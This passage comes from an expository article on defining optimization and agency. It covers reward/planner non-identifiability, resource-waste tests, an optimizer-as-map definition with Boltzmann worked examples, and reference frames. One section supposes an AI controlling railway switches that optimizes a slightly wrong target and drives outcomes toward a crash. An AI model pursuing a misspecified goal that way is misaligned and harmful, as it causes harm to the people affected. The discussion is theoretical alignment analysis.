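- It gets a reward of 1 for making exactly the move it makes, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so more observation can't show which pair is correct. A preference for simple pairs can't either. Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a short program, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy it produces. A short program can also build the last two pairs in the list from the policy, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives a pair of about the same complexity with the opposite goal.

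These results depend on the language used to measure complexity. In a contrived language, a single symbol could stand for the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to languages in which operations such as reversing a reward function are short.

They also conjecture that the pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. For humans, it would have to include many details of our biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and a person's own judgement may change. The conjecture is plausible for people, but for a mouse that dislikes cheese and plans well, the reasonable pair is probably about as simple as the others (own reasoning).

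Inferring goals may still be possible despite this result. People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. One such assumption would be that agents usually take the best action, which excludes the mouse that likes cheese and always chooses badly.

### Resources that a system could waste

Another way to block the argument is to look for waste of something measurable. Suppose someone pays $1 to exchange an apple for an orange, and then $1 to exchange the orange for an apple. They end up with the same apple and $2 less. The function in step 3 still fits, because it can assign 1 to this exact series of trades. But if we assume the person prefers more money when the fruit is the same, no utility function over fruit and money fits both trades. John Wentworth calls a resource that plays the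 role of money here a measuring stick of utility.

For a thermostat, the resource could be fuel. If it runs the heater and the air conditioning at the same time, it uses more fuel than it needs to keep the room at 20 degrees. For a mouse, it could be the number of steps to the cheese.

The test shows when a system fails to optimize, but passing it may not show that a system is optimizing. A rock uses no resources, so it wastes none. The absence of waste is informative only if the system could have wasted the resource (own reasoning). The test also fixes part of the goal in advance, because it assumes that the system aims to save the resource. Someone who enjoys trading fruit may consider the $2 well spent.

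### An optimizer as a map

A rock stays in the field whatever anyone would like it to do. This suggests judging an optimizer by how it would behave under many goals instead of one. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimizer as a map, Ω. It takes an optimizing power k ≥ 0, a target function g that assigns a value to each state of the world, and a prior distribution p that gives every state some probability. It returns a new distribution over states, Ω_k(g, p). The map must meet four conditions:

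1. With zero power, the distribution stays the same: Ω₀(g, p) = p.
2. More power never lowers the expected value of the target. If j < k, the expected value of g under Ω_j(g, p) is no higher than under Ω_k(g, p).
3. As k goes to infinity, the probability that g(x) > M approaches 1, for every M below the supremum of g.
4. As k goes to infinity, the expected value of g approaches its supremum.

The supremum of g is its highest value or, if it has none, the limit its values approach. If g is bounded, conditions 3 and 4 are equivalent. If g has no upper bound, a map that fails condition 3 could put nearly all the probability on worthless states and a tiny amount on better and better ones, so the expected value still rises. If g has no lower bound, a map that fails condition 4 could put nearly all the probability on good states and a tiny amount on worse and worse ones, so the expected value never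 approaches the supremum.

One map that meets all four conditions for a finite set of states is the Boltzmann optimizer, which uses the same exponential rule as MEG:

Ω_k(g, p)(x) = p(x) e^(k g(x)) / Σ p(y) e^(k g(y))

For three equally likely states worth 0, 3 and 4, it gives the following results (own calculation).

| Power k | Probability of worst | Probability of middle | Probability of best | Expected value |
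|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.265 | 0.721 | 3.68 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 3.99 |

The definition excludes the rock without measuring how complicated its goal is. If we represent the rock as a map that always returns the prior, it meets conditions 1 and 2 but fails 3 and 4 for every target that isn't constant. If we represent it as a map that always puts the rock in its field, it fails condition 1, and it fails 3 and 4 for every target that ranks another state higher (own working, for a finite set of states). The contrary taxi also fails, although it has the highest possible mutual information between goal and outcome.

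If the target is constant, only condition 1 restricts the map (own working). Conditions 2 and 4 hold because the expected value is the same under every distribution, and condition 3 holds because every state's value exceeds any M below the constant. For any power above zero, the map may leave the distribution unchanged, as the Boltzmann optimizer does, or move all the probability to one arbitrary state. Every behaviour is still optimal for a constant target, but this no longer makes every system an optimizer, because the map must also work for all other targets.

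In the limit of unlimited power, behaviour jumps when a slight preference becomes exact indifference, as do the invariant measures built on utility functions. The Boltzmann optimizer avoids this jump at any fixed power because its utilities have a fixed unit (own working).

Cross and colleagues wanted this general definition so they could study what happens when a powerful AI system optimizes for a target g that differs slightly from f, the value that humans place on each state. They call g *catastrophic* for f if, for every prior and every optimizer, the expected value of f approaches its lowest level as power grows. In their example, an AI system controls two railway switches with four possible settings, worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 to humans. The last setting causes a crash. The target g has the same values as f for the first three settings, but a value of 1 for the crash. With an even prior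 and a Boltzmann optimizer, the expected human value falls from 0.5 at k = 0 to 0.26 at k = 10, and is close to zero at k = 100 (own calculation).

A constant target is never catastrophic in this sense if humans prefer some states to others. The definition requires harm under every optimizer, and some optimizers given a constant target would move to the state humans like best (own working).

The definition describes an ideal process, and hardly any real system meets it. A thermostat can pursue 18 degrees or 20, but not a clean carpet. The seeking mouse pursues only one goal. We could restrict the definition to a smaller class of targets, but if the class contains only the goal of lying in the field, the rock can pass again if we let k = 0 stand for a rock dropped at random and any higher k for the rock where it is. We therefore have to fix the class before we look at the system (own reasoning).

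### Frames of reference

Each of these repairs depends on a choice by the observer, such as a list of goals, a language or a resource. Abel and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable for agency, which they describe as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Adapting an earlier account from philosophy, they list four requirements for agency and argue that each depends on a *reference frame*, meaning a set of prior commitments:

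- *A boundary.* If a person uses a stick to feel their way, the stick may be part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- *Being the source of its actions.* The test by Kenton and colleagues can find an agent with one choice of causal variables and none with another.
- *A goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if 20 were its goal, and a rock may have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Something other than behaviour has to decide which goals are meaningful.
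- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule that gives different responses to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. They present the argument as philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof of the claim to later work.

Agency and optimization can depend on a frame of reference and still be meaningful. The speed of a train also depends on a frame, but people who agree on the frame can measure it and be wrong about it. Some conclusions also hold in many frames. If we keep the inputs and outputs the same, a system whose output never changes can't count as adaptive under any rule about which changes count. A working thermostat whose dial is an input can count as adaptive, but a broken one whose output never changes can't (own reasoning).

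Frames can also be better or worse for a purpose. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's view could become a principle for choosing between frames by how well they predict or explain. The goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees lets us predict what a thermostat will do on days nobody has observed yet. A goal consisting of last week's exact sequence of heating and cooling fits last week perfectly but gives no predictions for those days.

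McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework shows which goals and beliefs an observer can consistently ascribe to an agent, but not which are natural or useful. They doubt that it ever helps to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying the agent believes it must act exactly as it does. They suspect that the missing criterion involves limits on memory and computation, which they have only begun to study.
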